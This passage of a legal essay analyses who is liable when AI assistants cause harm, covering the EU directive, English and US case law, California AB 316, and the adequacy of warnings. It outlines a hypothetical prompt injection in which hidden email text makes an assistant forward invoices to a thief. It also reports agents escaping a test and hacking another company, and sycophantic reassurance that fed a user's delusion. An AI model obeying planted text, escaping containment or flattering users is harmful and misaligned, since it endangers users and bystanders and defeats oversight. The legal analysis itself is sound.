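- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes a customer's files for no reason might qualify, but sycophancy probably would not, because a flattering reply looks like normal operation.

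Two further presumptions deal with causation. If the claimant has established the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. DataGuidance notes that the claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show excessive difficulty. The word "likely" lowers the burden of proof considerably in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, but perhaps very little in Ireland, where the claimant already needs only to show that a fact is more probable than not.

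The objection to these presumptions is that they may make companies pay for harm their models did not cause. Suicide is arguably a kind of damage typically consistent with a model that endorses suicidal plans, but people also take their own lives for reasons unrelated to any chatbot. In the first row of the table, the flaw caused at most 22 of every 100 injuries. If a court found the model defective and presumed causation in each case, the company would pay for all 100. Article 10 allows the company to rebut the presumption, but, like the claimant, it cannot replay the events to see what the person would have done without the flaw.

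The ordinary rule errs in the opposite direction. At the lower figure in the middle row, the flaw caused 45 of every 100 injuries, but the company pays nothing because the probability that the flaw caused any one claimant's injury is below 50 per cent. Neither rule is accurate in such cases, and the directive puts the risk of error on the company, which built the product and holds the records.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice had already accepted some of this reasoning under the 1985 directive. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, it held that national courts could infer causation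 from serious, specific and consistent evidence despite the lack of scientific consensus. But it rejected any rule that would treat causation as proved whenever certain facts were present.

Judges could apply the new presumptions to an assistant with similar caution, requiring evidence about the individual before accepting that the injury was typical of the flaw. Such evidence might be a change in the user's beliefs during the conversations or an act that followed the model's advice. A company could rebut the presumption with a log showing that the user had settled on the plan before mentioning it to the assistant, or with a replay in which the safer version responded the same way.

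## Who is responsible: the developer, the deployer, the user or an attacker?

Several companies and people usually contribute to what an assistant does, so a claimant has to decide which to sue. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer uses it to build an email assistant that can read, search and send messages. The owner of a small business asks the assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message comes from an attacker and contains white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward recent invoices and bank letters to an outside address. The assistant, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data, forwards them. The attacker then poses as a supplier and steals $100,000.

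The attacker has committed a crime and a deliberate tort, and is liable for the whole loss. But attackers often use false names, live abroad or have no money, so the owner will want to know whether the developer or deployer must also pay.

### What each party could have done

The developer controlled the model's training, and therefore how often the model obeys planted text. Security agencies have publicly described this kind of attack, so the developer could have foreseen it, though not this particular email. Better training could have made the attack less likely to succeed, but could not have ruled it out.

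The deployer controlled what the assistant could do. It knew that the assistant could access private correspondence and that anyone could email the owner. It could have required the owner's approval before the assistant sent anything to a new address. It could also have disabled sending while the assistant wrote a summary, which requires only reading. Neither precaution needs an advance in AI. The burden of taking precautions, B in Learned Hand's formula, is small. It is not zero, because people who must approve dozens of actions a day stop reading the requests.

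The owner controlled very little. A person who asks for a summary has no reason to search each message for invisible text. The owner would bear some blame only if they had done something more, such as switching off the approval step after a clear warning.

On these facts, the deployer is the most exposed of the three to liability. But often one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it connects ChatGPT to a user's email. It then can't blame a separate developer for the model or a separate deployer for the permissions.

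### When an attacker's crime breaks the chain

The deployer will argue that the crime, not its own conduct, legally caused the loss. As with crimes by an assistant's own user, that argument fails if the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator was liable because his carelessness lay in failing to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened".

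The owners of an empty cinema won a similar dispute in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). Vandals broke in and started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings, but the owners had no reason to expect a fire. The email deployer's position is much closer to the decorator's, because the main reason to restrict an assistant that reads strangers' messages is that a stranger may put instructions in one.

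The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered attackers in its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement to explain how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. It does not bind any court, but few judges have ruled on such harm, and lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

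Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. The taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not generally liable for them. But when an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both are liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

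A planted instruction fits both descriptions. A criminal wrote it, but the assistant forwarded the files without a request from anyone entitled to make one. The knife comparison suits a fraudster who asks an assistant to draft a deceptive email and sends it to a victim. In a prompt injection, the attacker exploits a weakness in the victim's own tool, so a better comparison is a lock that opens for anyone who asks. The taskforce's approach to autonomous acts seems to fit better, at least for the deployer. Even under its approach to misuse, the deployer had the power to prevent the harm.

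A&O Shearman's *AI liability* criticises the knife comparison for a different reason, pointing out that misuse of an AI model can have far more serious and widespread consequences than misuse of a knife. The firm still expects successful claims against general-purpose developers to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to impose a duty owed to an unlimited class of people.

An essay in the magazine Noema concludes that, under American negligence law, a developer that carries out the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable if someone then prompts the model to bypass its safeguards and uses it to run a scam. This would hold even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. That may be a fair forecast, but following standard practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because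 they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not shrink when a third party's act also contributes to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But a company harmed in this way could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can.

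### A business and its chatbot's statements

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a deployer's responsibility, though it concerned a false statement and involved no attacker. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could pay the ordinary fare and apply afterwards for the cheaper bereavement fare. The airline's policy, published on another page of the site, did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

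Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*). The tribunal held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

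The airline had also denied responsibility for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member read this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

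*Moffatt* provides less guidance on behavioural flaws than its fame suggests. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regrets that the tribunal did not explain how the airline had been careless. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested, and apparently did not rely on any disclaimer in its terms. A better-prepared company might have shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and that this answer was a rare error. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, the case applies an old rule about automated systems to a new setting, and a court has yet to decide how much testing is enough when a chatbot's answers vary.

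According to the UK statement, a court would probably attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it, for instance on its customer service page. The claimant must then prove carelessness. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that the taskforce would look for carelessness in human decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. On that approach, Moffatt's case would depend on questions such as whether anyone at the airline had asked the chatbot about refunds before launching it.

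This approach also protects the developer of the underlying model. The taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to be making a statement to the airline's customers, so a misinformed passenger would normally have to sue the airline.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that sells AI software can be an agent of its customers. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

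Workday replied that it sells software and does not employ the applicants. Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. It made no difference that software did the rejecting. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40, because that maker takes no part in the decision.

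At the hearing, Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly built a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it did not know. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be an agent, nobody would be liable.

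Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims proceed, but she did not find Workday liable for anything. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In June 2026 she held that under California's discrimination law Workday would be directly liable for what it did on the employers' behalf, whether or not the employers were also liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claim.

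The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company, not its software, and the decision depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. The ruling does not make the email deployer an agent of the business owner under tort law. Lin's comparison is still useful, because a company that supplies a tool for making decisions will find it harder to blame the customer than one that supplies a spreadsheet.

A bolder theory would treat the AI system like an employee. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents acting for their designers or users. *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) shows how far this liability might reach. A drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his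 ship turned some wheels on the dry dock where it lay, which flooded the dock and made the ship slide off its supports. Nobody had told him to touch the wheels or could have predicted that he would. The government still had to pay for the dock, because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its activity.

English law does not offer that route, according to the taskforce. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else could be vicariously liable. A claimant must usually find a person or company that was careless. Some organisations, however, owe duties that they cannot pass to anyone else. A hospital trust, for example, could be liable to a patient for a fault in a company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable care. The trust would then have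 to seek a contribution from that company.

### How far up the chain?

The taskforce mainly distinguishes between narrow and general-purpose systems. A company that develops a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. In most circumstances, the developer of a general-purpose model, which other companies adapt, is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

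That distinction is sensible for a surprising use. If a company builds a mining safety system on a model trained to write and answer questions, the company can test it for that work far better than the developer can. But the taskforce's wording gives the developer much less protection in the email case. Developers advertise their models' ability to read documents and use tools, so they could hardly call an email assistant an unforeseeable use. A developer's better argument is that it disclosed the remaining risk of prompt injection and the deployer ignored it.

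The taskforce also leaves open the possibility that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm it could do. It calls such liability "not impossible" but likely to be rare. This would matter most if a developer had not trained its system to resist planted instructions, when its competitors routinely did so.

### Hilbert's five layers

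Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers a general theory of how to divide responsibility in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. Hilbert argues that nobody needs to decide whether an AI system has intentions, because people made deliberate choices at every stage of its development and use. The theory divides those choices into five layers:

| Layer | Choices | Who makes them |
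|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the training rewards or penalises | Investors and the developer |
| 1. Training | Data, architecture and human feedback | The developer |
| 2. Deployment | System prompt, safeguards, audience and purpose | The deployer |
| 3. Use | Requests, instructions and deliberate misuse | The user |
| 4. Care after release | Watching for harm and correcting it | Users and operators |

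For each party, a court would ask whether the conduct was theirs, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility they should bear. Hilbert compares a developer to a manufacturer of dice. A manufacturer who puts the same number on every face knows what a customer will roll, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the possible results and their probabilities. The developer of a language model likewise chooses a process that produces some harmful responses, without choosing any one of them. A party is less to blame when its choice is less specific, but randomness does not remove the blame altogether.

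This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible because nobody wrote the harmful sentence. It also gives a claimant's lawyer a list of decisions to investigate. In the email case, the decision to let the assistant send messages without approval belongs to layer 2, and the missing alert when files went to an unknown address belongs to layer 4.

The theory works less well as a rule for deciding cases. Human choices also lie behind every knife and car, and most of them create no liability. A court still has to decide whether a choice was careless or the product defective, and identifying who made the choice does not settle that. Strict liability applies even to a manufacturer that made careful choices.

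Hilbert's main evidence that harmful behaviour reflects commercial choices is a child-safety test called KORA. On emotional grooming and manipulation, scores ranged from 0 per cent for Grok 4 to 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's scores rose from 8 per cent for GPT-4o to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77 per cent for GPT-5.4. The gap between companies is strong evidence that safer behaviour is feasible. The later fall is much weaker evidence of a choice, because an update can make a model worse in ways its developer did not intend or notice, as happened with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

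Prompt injection exposes a larger gap in the layers, which have no obvious place for the attacker. Hilbert suggests that it could shift causal responsibility towards "the user or intermediary", though a company with inadequate safeguards would remain liable. But the business owner only asked for a summary. The attacker's intention was by far the most specific, so a rule that grades responsibility by specificity would assign most of it to a person who will never pay. Tort law can also hold someone else liable. In *Stansbie*, the decorator was liable for a theft he did not intend, because preventing one was his job.

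Hilbert also cites *Mobley* as a case in which a company was "held liable as a principal", but Lin treated Workday as the alleged agent and has not held it liable. Hilbert therefore overstates how far courts have accepted the theory, though the error does not undermine the theory itself. Hilbert, who discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, acknowledges that courts need clearer precedents for dividing responsibility when many companies contribute to one system.

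### Dividing the loss

Suppose a court allows the business owner to sue in negligence and finds the attacker 50 per cent responsible, the deployer 30 per cent, the developer 10 per cent and the owner 10 per cent for switching off a warning. The owner's share reduces the award under comparative fault, which English lawyers call contributory negligence. In England, as the taskforce notes, this can reduce damages but not eliminate them. Many American states deny compensation to a claimant who was mostly to blame, and a few deny it to a claimant who was to blame at all.

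How much the owner actually receives depends on who bears the missing attacker's share. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full award from any one defendant, who may then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Some courts also refuse to compare carelessness with a deliberate crime and leave the criminal out of the calculation. The Supreme Court of Florida did so in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), in which a gunman had shot a customer in a Wal-Mart car park. The business owner's $100,000 loss would produce these results if the attacker pays nothing:

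| Rule | Deployer and developer pay | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, attacker counted | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Several liability, attacker counted | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Attacker left out (the other shares become 60, 20 and 20 per cent) | $80,000 | $20,000 |

The first two rows differ by the attacker's $50,000. The American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment (2000) recommends that a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong also bear the wrongdoer's share. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by blaming the criminal it should have kept out. The objection is that a company that played a small part may pay for nearly everything. California compromises by applying joint liability to economic losses, such as stolen money, and several liability to non-economic losses, such as distress.

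Courts may never make these calculations, because they usually leave purely financial losses to contract. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide liability. A deployer might obtain a warranty (a promise that the model meets a stated standard) or an indemnity (a promise to reimburse the deployer for claims against it). The developer might cap what it will pay.

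A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" if they cannot pass liability to their suppliers. Suppose the same attack costs 200 of the email deployer's customers $100,000 each, and the deployer has promised to compensate them in full. If its contract with the model's developer caps reimbursement at $500,000, the deployer must pay the other $19.5 million itself. Deployers can also try to limit their liability to customers, but consumer protection law restricts such terms, and an English business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

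A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. If the stolen letters had contained a customer's home address and a stalker had used it to find and injure her, she could sue the companies in negligence regardless of their contracts with each other. An indemnity would only determine which company ultimately paid her, and would be worthless if the company that gave it had become insolvent.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

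In October 2025 California enacted AB 316, which its author, Maggy Krell, called a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. That defence resembles the one the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

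The problem was largely hypothetical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that there were no examples of the defence succeeding, and cited *Moffatt* as an attempt. The industry group Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but they did not argue for the defence itself. The final text met that concern by still allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

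AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its model acted by itself, but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. Those two arguments rest on nearly the same evidence, so the law seems unlikely to change the result of many cases. It also does not ease the claimant's burden of proof. Its clearest effect may be on how fault is divided. An AI system is not a person or a legal entity, so a jury probably could not assign it 40 per cent of the blame and leave the claimant uncompensated for that share. The email deployer could still blame the attacker, who is a person.

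The law covers users as well as companies that build AI. An employer whose recruitment software rejects older applicants cannot defend itself by saying that the software acted on its own. A user who took reasonable care can still deny negligence, because the law only removes that defence and does not create new liability.

### Agents that act unasked

When there is no attacker and no harmful request, fewer parties can be blamed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with safeguards disabled got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, because it had trained the model, set up the test and given the agents their task. The other company had no part in the test and no contract with OpenAI for it.

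If that company sued for negligence in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that an intrusion of this kind was unforeseeable. The claimant would answer that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and set a capable system a difficult goal, and so had reason to make sure the system could not get out. Hilbert similarly argues that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal.

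In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups cited the incident in a much broader complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, filed in San Francisco. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and have no reliable way to control them. It also alleges that several of the companies were later reported to be investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events, including attempts to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police that Anthropic had disclosed.

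The groups are asking for an injunction, not compensation. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court can order each company to change its own practices without dividing the blame for any particular incident. But a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. The Supreme Court of California held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, and the companies will probably dispute whether these groups have done so. A judge may also hesitate to supervise a whole industry's research because of what went wrong in particular tests. No reported ruling has addressed the complaint.

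The allegations could matter in ordinary injury cases even if this suit fails. The complaint relies heavily on public warnings by the companies and their chief executives about AI escaping human control. A general warning of catastrophe does not show that a company should have foreseen a break-in at a particular business. A record of similar incidents is much better evidence, and each incident a company investigates makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

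Responsibility is less clear when an ordinary customer runs the agent. Suppose the business owner asks the email assistant to chase an unpaid invoice, and the assistant uses a saved password to enter the debtor's accounts system and change a record. The owner chose the task but did not ask for that step and may have had no reason to expect it. The deployer let the assistant use saved passwords, and the developer trained a model that works around obstacles. On the taskforce's approach, the debtor would probably succeed against the deployer, the developer or both if such behaviour was foreseeable. But according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the existing law. If the behaviour was unforeseeable and nobody was careless, the debtor would generally bear the loss under English law.

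## Does warning users of a known behaviour discharge the duty?

A company that cannot remove a behavioural flaw can still warn people about it. An adequate warning usually defeats a claim for failure to warn. It is a much weaker defence against a claim that the company should have designed the assistant to avoid the danger, and it may not protect someone who never saw it. Most assistants already carry some kind of warning, so the parties usually argue about whether it was adequate.

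### What makes a warning adequate

American courts ask whether a warning was reasonable for the people likely to use the product. It should cover the specific risk, how serious the harm could be, who is most exposed and how to avoid it. It must also appear where users will notice it.

ChatGPT has long displayed a line under its message box saying that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This is a reasonable warning about false statements, though it omits how serious the consequences could be. It does little to warn users about sycophancy, because few people would recognise constant agreement as a mistake. A specific warning might read: "This assistant tends to agree with you even when you are wrong, and can strengthen paranoid beliefs. Talk to someone you trust before acting on them." But people stop noticing warnings that rarely apply to them, and this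 one would appear in millions of conversations where it is irrelevant, such as requests for recipes.

Users also cannot tell from a general warning which answers to distrust. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a medical study in which two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A warning that chatbots make mistakes would have applied equally to both answers.

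### Who receives the warning

Companies disclose behavioural flaws in several places besides the line under the chat box. The terms of use usually mention that answers may be inaccurate. A system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests the developer ran and the weaknesses they revealed. An assistant can also display a warning at the moment of risk, such as a helpline number when a user mentions suicide.

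| Form of disclosure | A 15-year-old user | A business customer | A bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line under the chat box | Sees it, but learns only that answers can be wrong | Sees it, but needs more detail | Never sees it |
| Terms of use | Is unlikely to read them | Has lawyers who can read and negotiate them | Has not agreed to them |
| System card | Is very unlikely to read it | Has engineers who can read it and run their own tests | Could read it, but could do little about the risk |
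| Warning at the moment of risk | Sees it if the software detects the danger | Sees it, if the deployer has built it in | Benefits only if the user heeds it |

OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, so its warnings have to work for a 13-year-old. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company says users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. The Florida Attorney General replies that people can start chatting without an account, before they see any terms. Florida also alleges that parents receive alerts only if the family has chosen to link its accounts, and then only in "limited situations".

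For a teenager, the most promising warning is one given at the moment of risk, but the software has to recognise the risk. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, says that ChatGPT, unprompted, led the 15-year-old into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. He had no history of mental health problems and died by suicide after about three months of these conversations. If that account is right, much of the danger may have been in messages that a crisis detector would have treated as ordinary philosophy. A warning to his parents might have helped more, but only if it had described this kind of risk.

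An assistant can also undo its own warning. Florida cites researchers who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief caution and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. A jury could reasonably treat such a caution as no warning at all. OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times also shows that the company had many signs that the warnings were not working.

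In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can discharge its duty to warn users if it reasonably relies on a business customer to warn them, and has either warned that customer adequately or knows that the customer already understands the danger. A developer could therefore argue that a detailed system card discharged its duty to a deployer's users. The argument would be strong if the deployer were a hospital with its own safety staff, but weak if it were a two-person company selling a companion app to teenagers.

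A deployer that receives a warning and withholds it from users risks liability itself. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2009), a woman went blind after a severe reaction to a medicine. A software company had altered its program so that a pharmacy's leaflets left out some safety warnings. The law firm WSHB says this potentially made the company liable as an editor of the content rather than a passive transmitter. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, but a deployer that deletes a developer's warnings from its app would be in much the same position.

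Bystanders are the hardest to protect with a warning. Florida argues that neither consumers nor bystanders can avoid ChatGPT's dangers, because OpenAI does not make the public aware of them. This argument is more convincing for consumers, because the people shot at Florida State University could not have used a warning to protect themselves, even if they had known everything about ChatGPT's flaws.

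A warning can help a bystander if the company knows who is in danger. WSHB cites *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) as recognising a limited duty to warn in such cases. The owner of a modelling website allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to rape, and did not tell its users. However, the Ninth Circuit decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claim, and left open whether California law imposed a duty. The woman who reported her stalker to OpenAI has a similar argument, although she already knew about the danger and needed OpenAI to act on it.

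### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known American ruling on an assistant's disclaimers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case from Georgia. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). It also named the imaginary case *Gottlieb v. Walters*, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*.

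Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case in its favour without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025)). ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). It had also told him it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl already had a copy of the real complaint and admitted he had not believed the output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v.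 OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

Cason also found neither negligence nor actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the truth (ABA Journal). Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been. Finally, she found that Walters had no damages to recover, because Riehl never published the accusation and Walters conceded that it had not harmed him.

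The disclaimers helped OpenAI by affecting how a reader would understand the output and by showing that the company had taken care. Walters never saw them, but they were still relevant because defamation law protects a person's reputation with other people, and the one person who read the accusation did not believe it.

The ruling has limited reach because it comes from a trial court and the facts were unusually good for OpenAI. If Riehl had believed the accusation and published it, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on its disclaimers. A newspaper could not normally escape liability by printing "this story may contain errors" above an accusation of theft. Developers can reply that readers expect a newspaper to check its stories and know that ChatGPT does not, but that reply gets weaker as companies promote assistants for research.

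### When the flaw weakens the user's judgement

A disclaimer relies on users being sceptical, as Riehl was, and sycophancy can make them less so. The Florida Attorney General describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had broken modern encryption and was close to explaining the nature of the universe. Brooks repeatedly asked whether this was real or just role-play, and ChatGPT assured him that he was "not hallucinating this". A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent.

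Brooks tried to check, as the line under the chat box recommends. But he checked with the assistant, and the flaw that had produced his false belief also produced the reassurance. Both the warnings and the assistant's own remarks gave Riehl reasons for doubt, whereas the assistant contradicted the printed warning when it answered Brooks's specific question.

In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a woman died of a blood disorder after taking an antibiotic. The manufacturer had printed warnings about this risk, but its sales representatives had promoted the drug so heavily to doctors that a jury could find the warnings ineffective. The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict against the company. A claimant could argue that an assistant's personal reassurances likewise make a printed disclaimer ineffective. OpenAI could answer that it trained its assistant, the nearest equivalent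 to those sales representatives, to be honest, and that nobody at the company decided to reassure Brooks.

The argument also creates a problem for claimants. If a user was too deluded to heed the existing disclaimer, OpenAI will argue that he would have ignored a better one too, so the lack of one did not cause the harm. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but a California appeals court rejected that presumption in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas* (2010). A claimant in California therefore needs evidence that a specific warning would have worked, perhaps because it would have come before the belief took hold or because a relative would have seen it. Without that evidence, the user's loss of judgement supports a claim for defective design much better than one for failure to warn.

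### Warnings and safer designs

The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) let a seller assume that people would read and follow its warnings. If a product was safe when they did, it was not defective. The 1998 *Restatement* rejected that approach because people miss warnings, forget them and make mistakes. Under the newer rule, a company that can reasonably design a risk out must do so, and may not rely on a warning that would leave a significant part of the risk in place.

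*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how strict the newer rule can be. A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre forbade this and included a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design of the tyre's rim was available and competitors were already using it. The manufacturer was liable even though its label was correct, and more specific and prominent than the disclaimer under a chat box.

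Whether a warning is enough depends on how far the company could have reduced the flaw. If a developer has a less sycophantic model that is about as useful, it cannot keep selling the worse one with a notice that it flatters people. But some risk of hallucination and prompt injection remains even after reasonable work on the design, so a warning about that remaining risk is necessary and may be enough. A deployer that warns users that its email assistant might obey a stranger's hidden instructions will still have to explain why it did not require approval before the assistant sent files to a new address.

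A reasonable argument for giving warnings more weight is that some adults want an agreeable companion or a model with few restrictions, and a clear warning respects their choice where a mandatory redesign would not. The argument is strongest when the user understands the risk and bears it alone. It does not work for a 15-year-old, or for someone else the user might harm, such as the mother of a man whose delusions an assistant confirms.

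European Union law largely agrees with the 1998 *Restatement*. A court applying the new product liability directive must consider a product's labelling and instructions, but the preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also treats warnings as one factor in deciding whether a product is defective.

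### Warning users after release

Developers often learn about a behavioural flaw only after millions of people have started using a model. Section 10 of the 1998 *Restatement* makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. It sets out four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
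- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
- The seller can deliver the warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

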